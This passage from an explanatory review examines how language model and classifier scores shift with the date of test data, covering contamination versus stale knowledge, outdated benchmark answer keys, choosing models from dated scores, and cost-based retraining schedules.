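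Rankings also changed in the CoNLL-2003 study. Among the 21 models, one version of T5 rose 11 places when the test articles came from 2020 instead of 1996, while Flair, an older neural network, fell seven. Søgaard and colleagues found that the ranking of two versions of a word-labelling model reversed. Adding a layer that chooses all the labels in a sentence together raised the score from 95.2 to 96.2 on random splits, but lowered it from 93.0 to 92.7 on articles from another news agency. The change of agency may explain this reversal. *Time to Split* (2025) reports that rankings of recommendation systems are also distorted when researchers hold out each user's last action and ignore that other users' training data may come from later.

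Larger differences between models tend to remain when the split is chronological. Mu and colleagues found that BERT still beat logistic regression on all four rumour collections. In Liu's advertising data, three models trained on the same few days had the same order by AUC on the random split and on the nearest day at both starts, although the two neural networks were only about 0.002 apart on the random split. The clearest reversals were between models that differed in how much weight they gave to recent data or in how recent their pretraining text was, and neither does much to improve scores on a random split.

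## What can be measured on large language models that evaluators cannot retrain?

Outside researchers can't retrain GPT or Claude on text from 2015, but they can test each finished model on questions from different dates, which gives one row of a temporal matrix. The row shows whether the score changes with the date of the questions, but several causes can produce the same change.

### One model with two opposite trends

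Thomas and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, two OpenAI models from 2026, without web access or other tools. In a task called SCIDOCA, the models saw a paragraph from a scientific paper with its citations blanked out and had to match each blank to one of a list of papers. In StreamingQA, they answered questions about news stories from memory. Both models did worse on newer papers in SCIDOCA, which covered 2012 to 2025, but better on newer stories in StreamingQA, which covered 2007 to 2020.

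Both trends could have causes other than ageing. The news questions all date from years before the models' training ended, so the scores belong to backward cells. The models may do better on questions from 2020 than on those from 2007 because the web covers recent events more densely, or because the later questions are easier. In the citation task, the options include every paper the source paper cites. If scientists cite more papers than they did in 2012, there are more wrong options and the task has become harder for every model.

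Separating difficulty from staleness requires an aligned score for each year, and only OpenAI could train the models needed to produce those scores. Sol's and Luna's scores moved in the same direction, but that doesn't help much because the two models probably learned from similar text.

### Stale knowledge or contamination?

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its pretraining data contain little or nothing. Developers usually publish it to the nearest month or year. A finished model's forward cells begin at the cutoff, and evaluators often check whether the score falls there.

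A lower score on later test questions has two common explanations. The model may be stale, meaning it lacks facts that appeared after its training. Or its training data may have included the earlier test questions or their answers, which is called contamination. In that case, the earlier score overstated the model's ability, and the later score is more accurate.

A wrong answer sometimes shows that a model's knowledge is out of date. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, asked six models 3,511 questions about who held a post or owned a company in a given year. Llama 2, whose cutoff is September 2022, named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. Tuchel had left the club in December 2020, so the answer was already out of date at the cutoff. Naming a former coach suggests that the model is relying on old knowledge, while naming someone who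 never had the job suggests that it made the answer up.

Methods that used the models' own uncertainty to find outdated facts did about as well as chance, with an AUC of about 0.5. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity reached 0.83 to 0.95, but outsiders can use it only on models whose weights are public.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove that how much contamination has raised a model's scores cannot be determined from that model's dated scores alone. The models forecast yes-or-no events, and the error is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). For events before the cutoff, only the observed error can be measured, and it equals the error without leakage minus whatever the model gained from leaked answers. If the observed error averages 0.15, the error without leakage could be anything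 from 0.15 to 1, so the gain from leakage could be anything from 0 to 0.85. Testing more questions doesn't narrow this range.

Zhang and Stadie also show that the usual before-and-after comparison can suggest memorisation where there was none. They gave five leading models only questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better, relative to human forecasters, on the older half of the questions. They attribute this to recency, meaning that a model legitimately knows more about events close to its cutoff.

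A better test measures whether scores drop suddenly at the cutoff, because outdated knowledge should lower scores gradually, whereas memorised answers should stop helping immediately. It also subtracts the scores of models with other cutoffs to remove changes in difficulty that affect every model. Zhang and Stadie checked this test by further training two copies of an open model on the same documents, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of past forecasting questions. That copy's score dropped by 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the other.

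They then applied the test to LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems with release dates. The table shows how many percentage points each model's success rate fell at two dates, compared with models with 2025 cutoffs.

| | Fall at October 2023 | Fall at April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o (cutoff October 2023)** | 9.0 | −5.0 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet (cutoff April 2024)** | 1.7 | 9.5 |

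Each model's performance fell significantly only at its own cutoff, which harder problems or gradual ageing would not easily explain. The evidence for newer models is mixed. Four models, including GPT-5.5, showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs when compared with models from other families. But GPT-5.5 showed one when compared with forecasts that related OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known. The comparisons that found no significant jump could have missed moderate leakage.

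Evaluators still use simpler checks. *InteractBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, plots the average score on all problems released from a given year onwards and finds no sudden change for six recent models as that year gets later. Neighbouring points on the curve share most of their problems, which would smooth out a jump. Even a flat curve would not rule out contamination, because leaked answers could raise scores on older problems, and if those problems are also harder, the two effects could cancel out.

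### The form of the questions

How researchers write the questions can determine whether accuracy falls after a model's cutoff. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of question made from the same collection of arXiv papers. A language model made both kinds, by turning theorems into problems that take at least five steps to solve and by blanking out important terms in abstracts. The table shows the change in accuracy after each model's cutoff, in percentage points, for the three models that answered both kinds.

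| | Reasoning problems, physics | Blanks in abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | +3.7 | −0.7 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | +5.1 | −2.3 |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | +2.5 | −1.5 |

Across eight models and two subjects, accuracy on the reasoning problems rose by an average of 2.2 points after the cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 3.8. Accuracy on the blanks fell slightly, but Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error for those falls. On blanks from another set of papers, the accuracy of three older models fell further, by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

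Zhang and colleagues can't fully explain the rise, but suggest that later arXiv papers may contain more trivial results. That would make the later problems easier for every model, which fits the rise in physics scores for all eight models even though their cutoffs ranged from October 2023 to January 2025.

They also had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same program would still solve each one. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear fall in performance after their training cutoffs on the original wording, but no longer did on the new wording. Contest problems seldom depend on current events, so staleness is unlikely to have caused the original fall. More likely, the models recognised old problems, and rewriting made them harder to recognise.

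Rewriting had less effect on questions about news events, where GPT-4o mini's drop shrank from 7.6 points to 5.0. Some drop should remain, because new wording can't give a model knowledge of events it never read about.

A smaller experiment supports the idea that rewriting hides contamination. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced how the model handled each question. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the reasoning problems. A contaminated source can therefore produce questions that show no fall, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the absence of a fall does not prove a benchmark is clean.

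### When the answer key is out of date

A model can also lose points for a correct answer when the benchmark's official answer is out of date. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country, so a model that answers India gets no credit. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for outdated answers in five popular benchmarks. They picked out the questions whose answers change over time and compared the official answers with those that an automated web search found in July 2025. The percentages below refer only to these questions.

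| Benchmark | Released | Official answer outdated | Up-to-date answer marked wrong (range over eight models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 11–22% |

The figures are rough, because human checkers judged only about 90% of the retrieved answers to be accurate. BoolQ's 64% looks especially doubtful. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, so even random answers would disagree with the key only about half the time, and nearly two-thirds of the facts are unlikely to have reversed in six years.

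Jiang and colleagues also conclude that outdated answer keys lower newer models' scores more, citing high rates for GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B. But the search system that produced the "current" answers used both models, so some of their agreement with those answers may come from shared mistakes.

In a temporal matrix, an outdated answer key would distort the comparison down a column. A model trained on newer text would lose points for each fact it had updated, so retraining could appear to lower accuracy. One remedy is to put a year in every question, since the answer to "Who coached the team in 2019?" doesn't change.

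### Small models as stand-ins

To find out why a score changes, evaluators need more rows in the matrix. One option is to train small models on different periods and use them as stand-ins for the large one. Thomas and colleagues did this with their 35 models of 411 million parameters, one for each year of FineWeb-Edu (2013–2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013–2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013–2024). Each was trained on about 8.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

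They report the excess loss:

ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t)

This is the staleness loss for a model trained on year s and tested on year t, with the subtraction reversed because L is an error and lower is better.

In all three collections, excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the years, and it grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text. Thomas and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not measure variation between runs. A smooth pattern that appears three times is still unlikely to be due to chance, although the collections are not independent because they all come from Common Crawl.

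Web archives may explain part of the difference between directions. A page collected in 2020 may have been online since 2012, so a later crawl contains a lot of old text, while an early crawl can't contain text written after it. A newer model would then have an advantage on old pages even if language had changed equally in both directions.

Common Crawl also widened its coverage in 2017, when it began adding pages within two links of the million most popular websites. The excess loss of a model trained on 2016 text and tested on 2018 text therefore reflects new kinds of website as well as new events and new language. Training on a fixed list of websites would help separate these causes, but Thomas and colleagues did not try it.

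### Models with controlled cutoffs

Li and colleagues trained seven larger models from scratch on web text, with cutoffs roughly two years apart between May 2013 and July 2024. They did this at both one billion and three billion parameters. The training is cumulative, and the model with the 2024 cutoff is the reference for every month.

The table shows how much higher the three-billion-parameter models' perplexity was than the reference, converted from the published differences in log-perplexity.

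| Test text | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation | +21.7% | +3.6% |
| General web pages | +17.7% | −0.3% |
| Stack Overflow answers | +15.7% | +1.2% |
| News sites | +11.3% | −0.7% |
| Wikipedia pages | +6.8% | +0.4% |
| NumPy documentation | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Answers to mathematics questions | −2.2% | −2.5% |

A model with an early cutoff was trained on plenty of text about the programming library NumPy, whose origins go back to 1995, but none about PyTorch, a library that appeared in 2016. On mathematics, older models did slightly better than the 2024 reference, even on answers written after their cutoffs, because the most useful math pages were in crawls from before 2016.

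General web pages had a larger forward loss than news, even though news is about current events. A change in the mix of websites could explain this. Li and colleagues found that the shares of news and Wikipedia pages in their data also dropped sharply in 2017.

The forward losses may be slightly too high, because models with earlier cutoffs were also trained on fewer tokens, the first on half as many as the last. The backward losses on web text are close to zero, which suggests that this difference mattered little, though most backward cells come from the later, better-trained models.

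Li and colleagues also tried updating one model month by month, which takes less compute. When each update used only new text, perplexity on older web pages ended up 8.5% above the reference. When half of each update was old text, it ended up 0.7% above. The forward loss was about 16% either way. In a matrix built from an updated model, the training method therefore strongly affects the backward cells but hardly affects the forward cells.

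Some model families have a cutoff for every year. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) describes an early series trained under strict date limits. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models that follow instructions. Its ChronoGPT-Instruct series has 26 models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. The series was built for financial research, where a model trained on text about what later happened to a company would make past share prices look predictable.

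To check for leaks, each ChronoGPT model was given three successive US presidents and asked for the next. No model gave the right answer for an election after its cutoff. The test is weak because the models also missed 16 of the 83 presidents they should have known, so some failures on future presidents may reflect a lack of ability. Strict dating also limits how much training text is available. In a comparison with a small Qwen chat model from 2024, which had about 31 times as much pretraining text, an automatic judge preferred ChronoGPT's answers only 13% to 17% of the time.

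Even a well-documented cutoff can give a misleading idea of what a model knows. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained a six-billion-parameter model on web crawls from 2018 to 2025 in date order, saving a copy after each year. They compared it with a model of the same size trained on crawls from 2020 to 2024 in random order, as is usual. Their test has more than 7,000 questions about facts that change, such as who coached a basketball team, and each question names a year.

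The two models finished training with about the same general ability, but the one trained in date order knew more recent facts. The shuffled model did best on older years, possibly because older facts had appeared in more of the crawls. Open models from other developers also did worse on recent facts, including facts from before their cutoffs. A row labelled "2024" may therefore describe a model whose knowledge is strongest for several years earlier. The saved yearly copies avoid much of this problem, but the later ones had more training, so newer text only partly explains the improvement from one copy to the next.

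### Fine-tuning on dated prompts

Evaluators can also keep pretraining fixed and vary only the date of the fine-tuning data. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) did this in their LENS study, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They fine-tuned three open models (Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 billion) on each of 27 sets of conversations, producing 81 models. The conversations were in English and came from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024.

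The tests over time used conversations sorted by date and divided into 12 periods. One model was trained on conversations up to an early period, and a comparison model was trained on an equally large sample that ran up to the test period. Both answered the same 100 prompts from the test period, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. There were 64 of these settings, plus 56 that compared groups of users and 72 that compared places.

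The "73% average loss" reported in the study means that the comparison model won 73% of the contests, not that accuracy fell. A judge's preference doesn't measure how much better an answer is, so a small, consistent difference could produce a high loss rate.

The average also covers all three kinds of setting, and the time setting does not appear to be the worst. Models tested on a different group of users lost 88% of contests. In one example of the time setting, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the first four periods and tested four periods later lost 53% of contests and tied 15%. Two equally good models with the same number of ties would each lose about 42%, so the older model was modestly behind.

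Seegmiller and Preum also measured how much the prompts had changed. One of their measures, MAUVE, is lower when collections of text have less in common. It averaged 0.54 between periods and 0.05 between places, so prompts differed far more by place than by date. Over time, loss rates tended to be higher when the prompts had changed more.

The prompts may not be the only cause. WildChat's answers came from several OpenAI models, and the fine-tuned models learned to imitate them. If better models supplied more of the later answers, the comparison model would have been trained on better answers as well as newer prompts.

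### What carries over to the largest models?

The direction of the effect probably carries over to larger models. Models with 411 million, one billion and three billion parameters all did worse on text from after their training than on text from before it. In Li and colleagues' study, the larger size did not help, as average forward loss on web pages was 16.6% at one billion parameters and 17.7% at three billion. Agarwal and Nenkova saw similar trends at different sizes in earlier experiments with smaller models.

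The size of the effect is much less certain. The leading commercial models are far larger than any of these stand-ins, and they get long additional training after pretraining. In addition, most of the year-by-year results are in perplexity, and nobody has shown how many more questions a model gets wrong when its perplexity rises by 18%. Li and colleagues looked for accuracy-based versions of their tests, but found it hard to get results that stood out from the noise.

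Web search is another large gap in the evidence. People often use it with commercial models, but Thomas and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 without it, and none of the stand-in studies used it. Search should help with recent facts, since older models can answer questions about new events when given the relevant article. But it could also mislead them by returning old pages. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and many of these passages are old. Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts 2.7 points more often than with the official answers when it didn't have the passage, and 12.2 points less often when it did.

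Search also makes the matrix harder to define, because a model that can read today's web is no longer limited to information from its training period. It may look up the answers to questions about past events. A fair test would need either an archive that limits the model to pages from before each question's date, or questions about events that haven't happened yet.

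## Do these measurements help to choose a model or a retraining date?

A team choosing a model needs to know how well the model will do on next year's text, but can test it only on existing text. Teams usually pool all the test examples, whatever their dates, into one score. Thomas and colleagues checked whether keeping the dates leads to better predictions and better choices.

### Predicting the next score

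The study tested 13 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families on 12 dated datasets. It also tested the six Qwen3 models in a mode where they reason before answering, and counted these as separate models, for a total of 19. The tasks included classifying patents, recognising which earlier case a court opinion cites and answering questions about company reports. Each model's scores on a dataset form one row of a temporal matrix, and the aim was to predict the next cell in the row from the cells before it.

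The average of all past scores represents the usual practice. The simplest alternative uses only the latest score. The others are a straight line through the past scores, exponential smoothing (a weighted average that gives older scores less weight) and Chronos-2, a pretrained model for forecasting time series. The table shows the average error in points. The last column uses public results for 28 models on LiveCodeBench, the collection of programming problems.

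| Prediction | Next year | Next month | Next month, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average of all past scores** | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| **Latest score** | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| **Straight line** | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| **Exponential smoothing** | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| **Chronos-2** | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

Using only the latest score cut the prediction error by about a third for yearly scores, a fifth for monthly scores and 45% on LiveCodeBench. Predictions from a single score got worse the older the score was, and the largest errors grew the most. For monthly predictions, the 90th-percentile error was 2.5 points higher with a four-year-old score than with last month's.

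Exponential smoothing takes a few lines of code and did almost as well as Chronos-2 at forecasting monthly scores. For yearly scores, extending a straight line was clearly worse than assuming no change, which is a reason not to project a fitted rate of decay into the next year.

Most of the test text in the 12 datasets is older than the models, so most of these predictions concern backward cells. They show that a model's score changes gradually with the date of the test text, but they are weaker evidence of how its performance changes after its knowledge cutoff. LiveCodeBench provides some evidence on this. When Thomas and colleagues used only problems released after each model's cutoff, both as history and as the target, the latest score still predicted the target with 39% lower error than the average did, so memorised answers to old problems can explain only part of its advantage.

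### Choosing between models

A better prediction is useful here only if it leads to a better choice. Regret measures the loss from a wrong choice. It is the best available model's score minus the chosen model's score, both in the target period. If a team picks a model that scores 78.5 when the best available model would have scored 80, the regret is 1.5 points.

Thomas and colleagues drew every possible shortlist of a given size from the 19 models and picked the model with the highest predicted score from each. With yearly data, choosing by the latest score or by Chronos-2's forecast found the best model more often than choosing by the average of past scores, and roughly halved the share of choices with a regret above two points. Choosing by the average did worst on arXiv titles, where it led to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in all 11 target years, although the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3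 in reasoning mode was the best model in ten of them. Llama's higher scores on the oldest titles kept its average ahead.

With monthly data, using the latest score gave more accurate predictions than using the average, but led to worse choices between models. This is possible because an error that affects every model equally doesn't change their order. Suppose two models will score 70 and 72. Predictions of 65 and 67 are each five points too low, but they still rank the better model first. Predictions of 71 and 70 are off by only one and two points, but they rank the worse model first.

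To measure this effect, Thomas and colleagues took the average error of all 19 models on a dataset in a given period and subtracted it from each model's error. Only the remainder can affect the ranking. The table shows, before and after this subtraction, how much lower the error was than when using the average of past scores.

| | All error | Without the shared part |
|---|---|---|
| **Latest score, yearly** | 35% | 26% |
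| **Chronos-2, yearly** | 37% | 23% |
| **Latest score, monthly** | 20% | 3% |
| **Chronos-2, monthly** | 38% | 23% |

Nearly all of the latest monthly score's advantage came from tracking how hard the test text was for every model. A much smaller share of Chronos-2's advantage came from this, and Chronos-2 also chose better than the average.

Small monthly samples are a likely reason for the difference. In one task, models summarize medical abstracts in a fixed format, and each summary is scored as a pass or a fail. The task has 10,000 abstracts for each year but only about 740 for each month. For a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points for a year and 1.8 for a month. The monthly error is large enough to reorder models with similar pass rates.

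### How far back should test data go?

Adding older test examples reduces this noise but makes the score less current. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, work out how to balance the two. They estimate a model's current error by averaging over the last k periods, and show that with high probability the estimate is wrong by no more than

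bias(k) + noise(k)

The bias term is the largest difference between the model's true error now and its true error in any of the k periods. Lengthening the window can increase this term but never reduce it. The noise term shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

If there is one example per period and the true error changes by at most Δ from one period to the next, the bound is roughly

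(k − 1)Δ + 1/√k

The best window is then proportional to Δ^(−2/3), and the remaining uncertainty is proportional to Δ^(1/3). If the world changes eight times as fast, the best window becomes a quarter as long and the remaining uncertainty doubles.

Nobody knows Δ in practice, so Han and colleagues choose the window from the data. For each window, they check whether the average differs from those of shorter windows by more than noise would explain, and they treat any excess as a sign of bias. They then pick the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and noise, and prove that the result is nearly as good as if the best window had been known.

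The method compares two models using the difference between their errors on each example. A change that makes the text harder for both models by the same amount cancels out, as the shared error does in the experiments by Thomas and colleagues. The window can therefore be longer than the one used to estimate either model's score. For more than two models, the method uses a knockout tournament.

They tried the method on two prediction problems, neither of which involved a language model. One was to estimate the weekly share of arXiv machine-learning preprints about deep learning, with five test papers a week. The other was to predict the prices of flats in Dubai from monthly sales. The table shows the error of the models chosen with different windows of test data.

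| Window in periods | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | Chosen by the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **arXiv (error × 1,000)** | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| **Dubai flats** | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.071 |

The share of deep-learning papers drifted slowly and each week had few papers, so long windows did best. Flat prices changed more abruptly, and windows of more than 16 months did badly. The automatic choice avoided the worst result on both problems but was not the best on either. A fixed window of 16 periods did equally well on both, though a team starting out would have had no particular reason to choose 16.

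The method estimates how good a model is now, so it does not predict how good the model will be next year. It also does not use trends or seasonal patterns.

### When a ranking lasts

The ranking of models sometimes hardly changes, even when the data change a great deal. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 retrieval models on the contents of ten software repositories as they stood in October 2024 and October 2025. It used 203 questions about LangChain, a programming toolkit for building applications on language models, from the document retrieval benchmark FreshStack.

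LangChain's repository shrank by two-thirds that year, and its share of the relevant documents fell from 51% to 25%. A language model judged again which documents were relevant. Kuissi and colleagues then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 when the rankings are identical.

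| Measure | Kendall's tau | Pairs that changed order, out of 91 | Regret from keeping the 2024 winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant documents found in the top 50** | 0.978 | 1 | 0 |
| **Relevance and variety of the top 10** | 0.846 | 7 | 0.002 |
| **Key facts covered by the top 20** | 0.692 | 14 | 0.005 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. Even on the measure with the most changes, a team that kept the 2024 winner would have lost only half a point out of 100. The winner and its replacement were two sizes of the same model, Qwen3, so a tau of 0.692 overstates how much the change mattered to anyone choosing a system.

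The test was also mild, because the questions and the facts needed to answer them stayed the same and only the documents moved. Much of the material that LangChain dropped had counterparts in related repositories, so all but one of the 640 key facts still had a supporting document. Kuissi and colleagues doubt that the result would hold for a source such as Wikipedia, where the answers themselves can change.

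Dates matter most for a ranking when the leading models have close scores and different strengths. They also matter when the test data go back many years. All three conditions held for Llama and Qwen3 on arXiv titles, whereas the FreshStack comparison covered one year and its two leaders were closely related. A practical check is to plot the difference in score between the two leading models for each period. If the difference stays level, pooling all the periods gives the most precise comparison. If it has a trend, recent periods should carry more weight. If it changes sign, the pooled score may favour the wrong model.

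How long a comparison stays valid also depends on the kind of text. Thomas and colleagues pretrained some models on all web text up to a given year and others on only the last five years, then used earlier test results to predict which would do better the next year. Predictions from the latest yearly results were right 97% of the time. With five-year-old results, accuracy fell to 51% for web text, about chance, but hardly changed for medical abstracts and arXiv papers.

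### From a horizon to a retraining interval

Once a team has chosen a model, the matrix can help the team decide how long to keep it. The stability horizon is the longest gap between the training and test periods at which the model's loss stays within some limit. It gives the latest acceptable date for retraining, though the cheapest date may be earlier or later.

Suppose a service classifies a million posts a year. Each error costs it $0.50, and each retraining, including new labels, costs $40,000. The service's matrix shows that a model loses two points of accuracy, compared with an up-to-date one, for each year the text is newer than its training data. One point is 10,000 errors, or $5,000 a year, so staleness costs $10,000 in the model's first year of use, $20,000 in its second and $30,000 in its third.

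| Years between retrainings | Retraining, per year | Staleness, per year | Total, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| 3 | $13,300 | $20,000 | $33,300 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 |
| 5 | $8,000 | $30,000 | $38,000 |

Retraining every three years is cheapest. If the service can't accept a loss of more than five points, the team has to retrain every two years, which costs about $1,700 a year more. The total cost changes little between two-year and four-year schedules, so the team doesn't need a very precise estimate of decay. Retraining every year would cost 50% more than retraining every three years.

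When the loss grows in a straight line, the best interval between retrainings is about √(2c/a), where c is the cost of one retraining and a is how much the yearly cost of staleness rises with each year of the model's age. Here that is √(80,000/10,000), or about 2.8 years. Halving the cost of retraining would shorten the interval only to two years.

How the loss grows over time matters as much as its size. If the model lost six points in the first year and none after that, retraining would never be worthwhile, because the new model would lose the same six points in its first year of use. Averaging the loss over all gaps hides the difference between this case and steady decay.

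*When to retrain a machine learning model* addresses the general problem, in which retraining need not happen at regular intervals. The total cost is the number of retrainings times the cost of each, plus the cost of the errors made by whichever model is in use. With a complete matrix of error rates, a computer can find the schedule with the lowest total cost. But when the decision is made, the cells for future periods are missing. The paper's method predicts them by regression from the training period, the test period, the gap between them and measures of how the data have changed. It then retrains if a cautious estimate of the total cost is lower with retraining than without.

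The paper compared this method with drift detectors, which trigger retraining whenever the data or the errors change significantly. On electricity prices, one such detector retrained once on average, regardless of the retraining cost. The best possible schedule, chosen with full knowledge of the future, retrained 5.6 times on average when that cost was low and never when it was high. The cost-based method retrained 2.5 times in the low-cost case and 0.1 times in the high-cost case. Its total cost was 16% above the best possible in the first case and almost equal to it in the second, while the detector's was 28% and 22% above. The tests used mostly tables and images, and the method started with several past periods of data, which a new service would not have.

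A change in the data also does little harm if it affects inputs that users rarely send. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) therefore defines the cost of staleness by the model's errors on the queries it receives.

### What retraining and new labels gained

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, trained a T5 model once, on news from January 2012, and compared it with one that they updated every month. The gap in perplexity widened over time, with the old model's reaching about 30% above the updated model's. Some of this gap may reflect the amount of training, because the updated model also learned from many more articles. The 30% figure also doesn't measure how much worse the old model's summaries were.

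A model's next set of parameters is harder to predict than its next score. Madaan and colleagues also tried to prepare a model for the future without any future data. They averaged the parameters of past models, shrank those of the latest model slightly, or moved the parameters further in the direction they had been changing. Across news, paper titles, satellite images and yearbook portraits, none of these methods consistently beat the latest model. Shrinking helped on the two news tasks but not on the others. When they extended the trend, the best step was often small or even negative, where a negative step moves the parameters backwards.

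A team that does retrain must decide which text to label. Thomas and colleagues simulated this choice on the task of classifying descriptions of software vulnerabilities by the type of underlying weakness. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the same number of labelled examples from either all earlier years or only the latest one. Examples from the latest year gave higher accuracy on the following year in all 20 combinations of year and number of examples, by 2.63 points on average.

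That gain required no additional labels, but it comes from a single task in a fast-moving field. The experiment also assumes the team is buying all its labels at once, so it doesn't justify discarding old labels a team already has.

The first retraining may bring most of the benefit. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* studied loan defaults from 2010 to 2018. A model that was never retrained had an average AUC of 0.608, and retraining every year raised it to 0.661 at a cost of 45 units. A policy that reacted to changes in the data retrained the model once and adjusted its probabilities twice. It reached 0.641 at a cost of 12 units, about 60% of the gain for about a quarter of the cost. The comparison favors this policy because the researchers chose its thresholds after seeing the whole period.

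### Late labels and sudden events

The loan study also assumes that each year's outcomes are known by the end of that year, although borrowers can default much later. Even when labels are ready, training and checking a new model take time, and *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the old model keeps making predictions until the new one is in service.

If labels arrive a year late in the worked example, every new model starts with a loss of four points instead of two, and every schedule costs $10,000 more a year. Retraining every three years is still cheapest. But if the limit on loss is five points, a model now lasts one year instead of two.

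A matrix can't predict the effect of an event unlike anything in the period it covers. For example, no rate of decay fitted to the German newspaper comments from before March 2020 would have predicted how far the older classifier fell behind when the pandemic arrived. Madaan and colleagues point out more generally that, without assumptions about how the data will change, no method can guarantee good results on future data.

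A retraining schedule therefore needs regular accuracy checks alongside it. If a model is about 80% accurate, a random sample of 400 newly labelled posts measures its accuracy with a standard error of two percentage points. Monthly samples of that size would reveal a sudden ten-point drop almost at once. A decline of two points a year would take many months of pooled samples to detect, so the matrix is a better guide to such slow changes.
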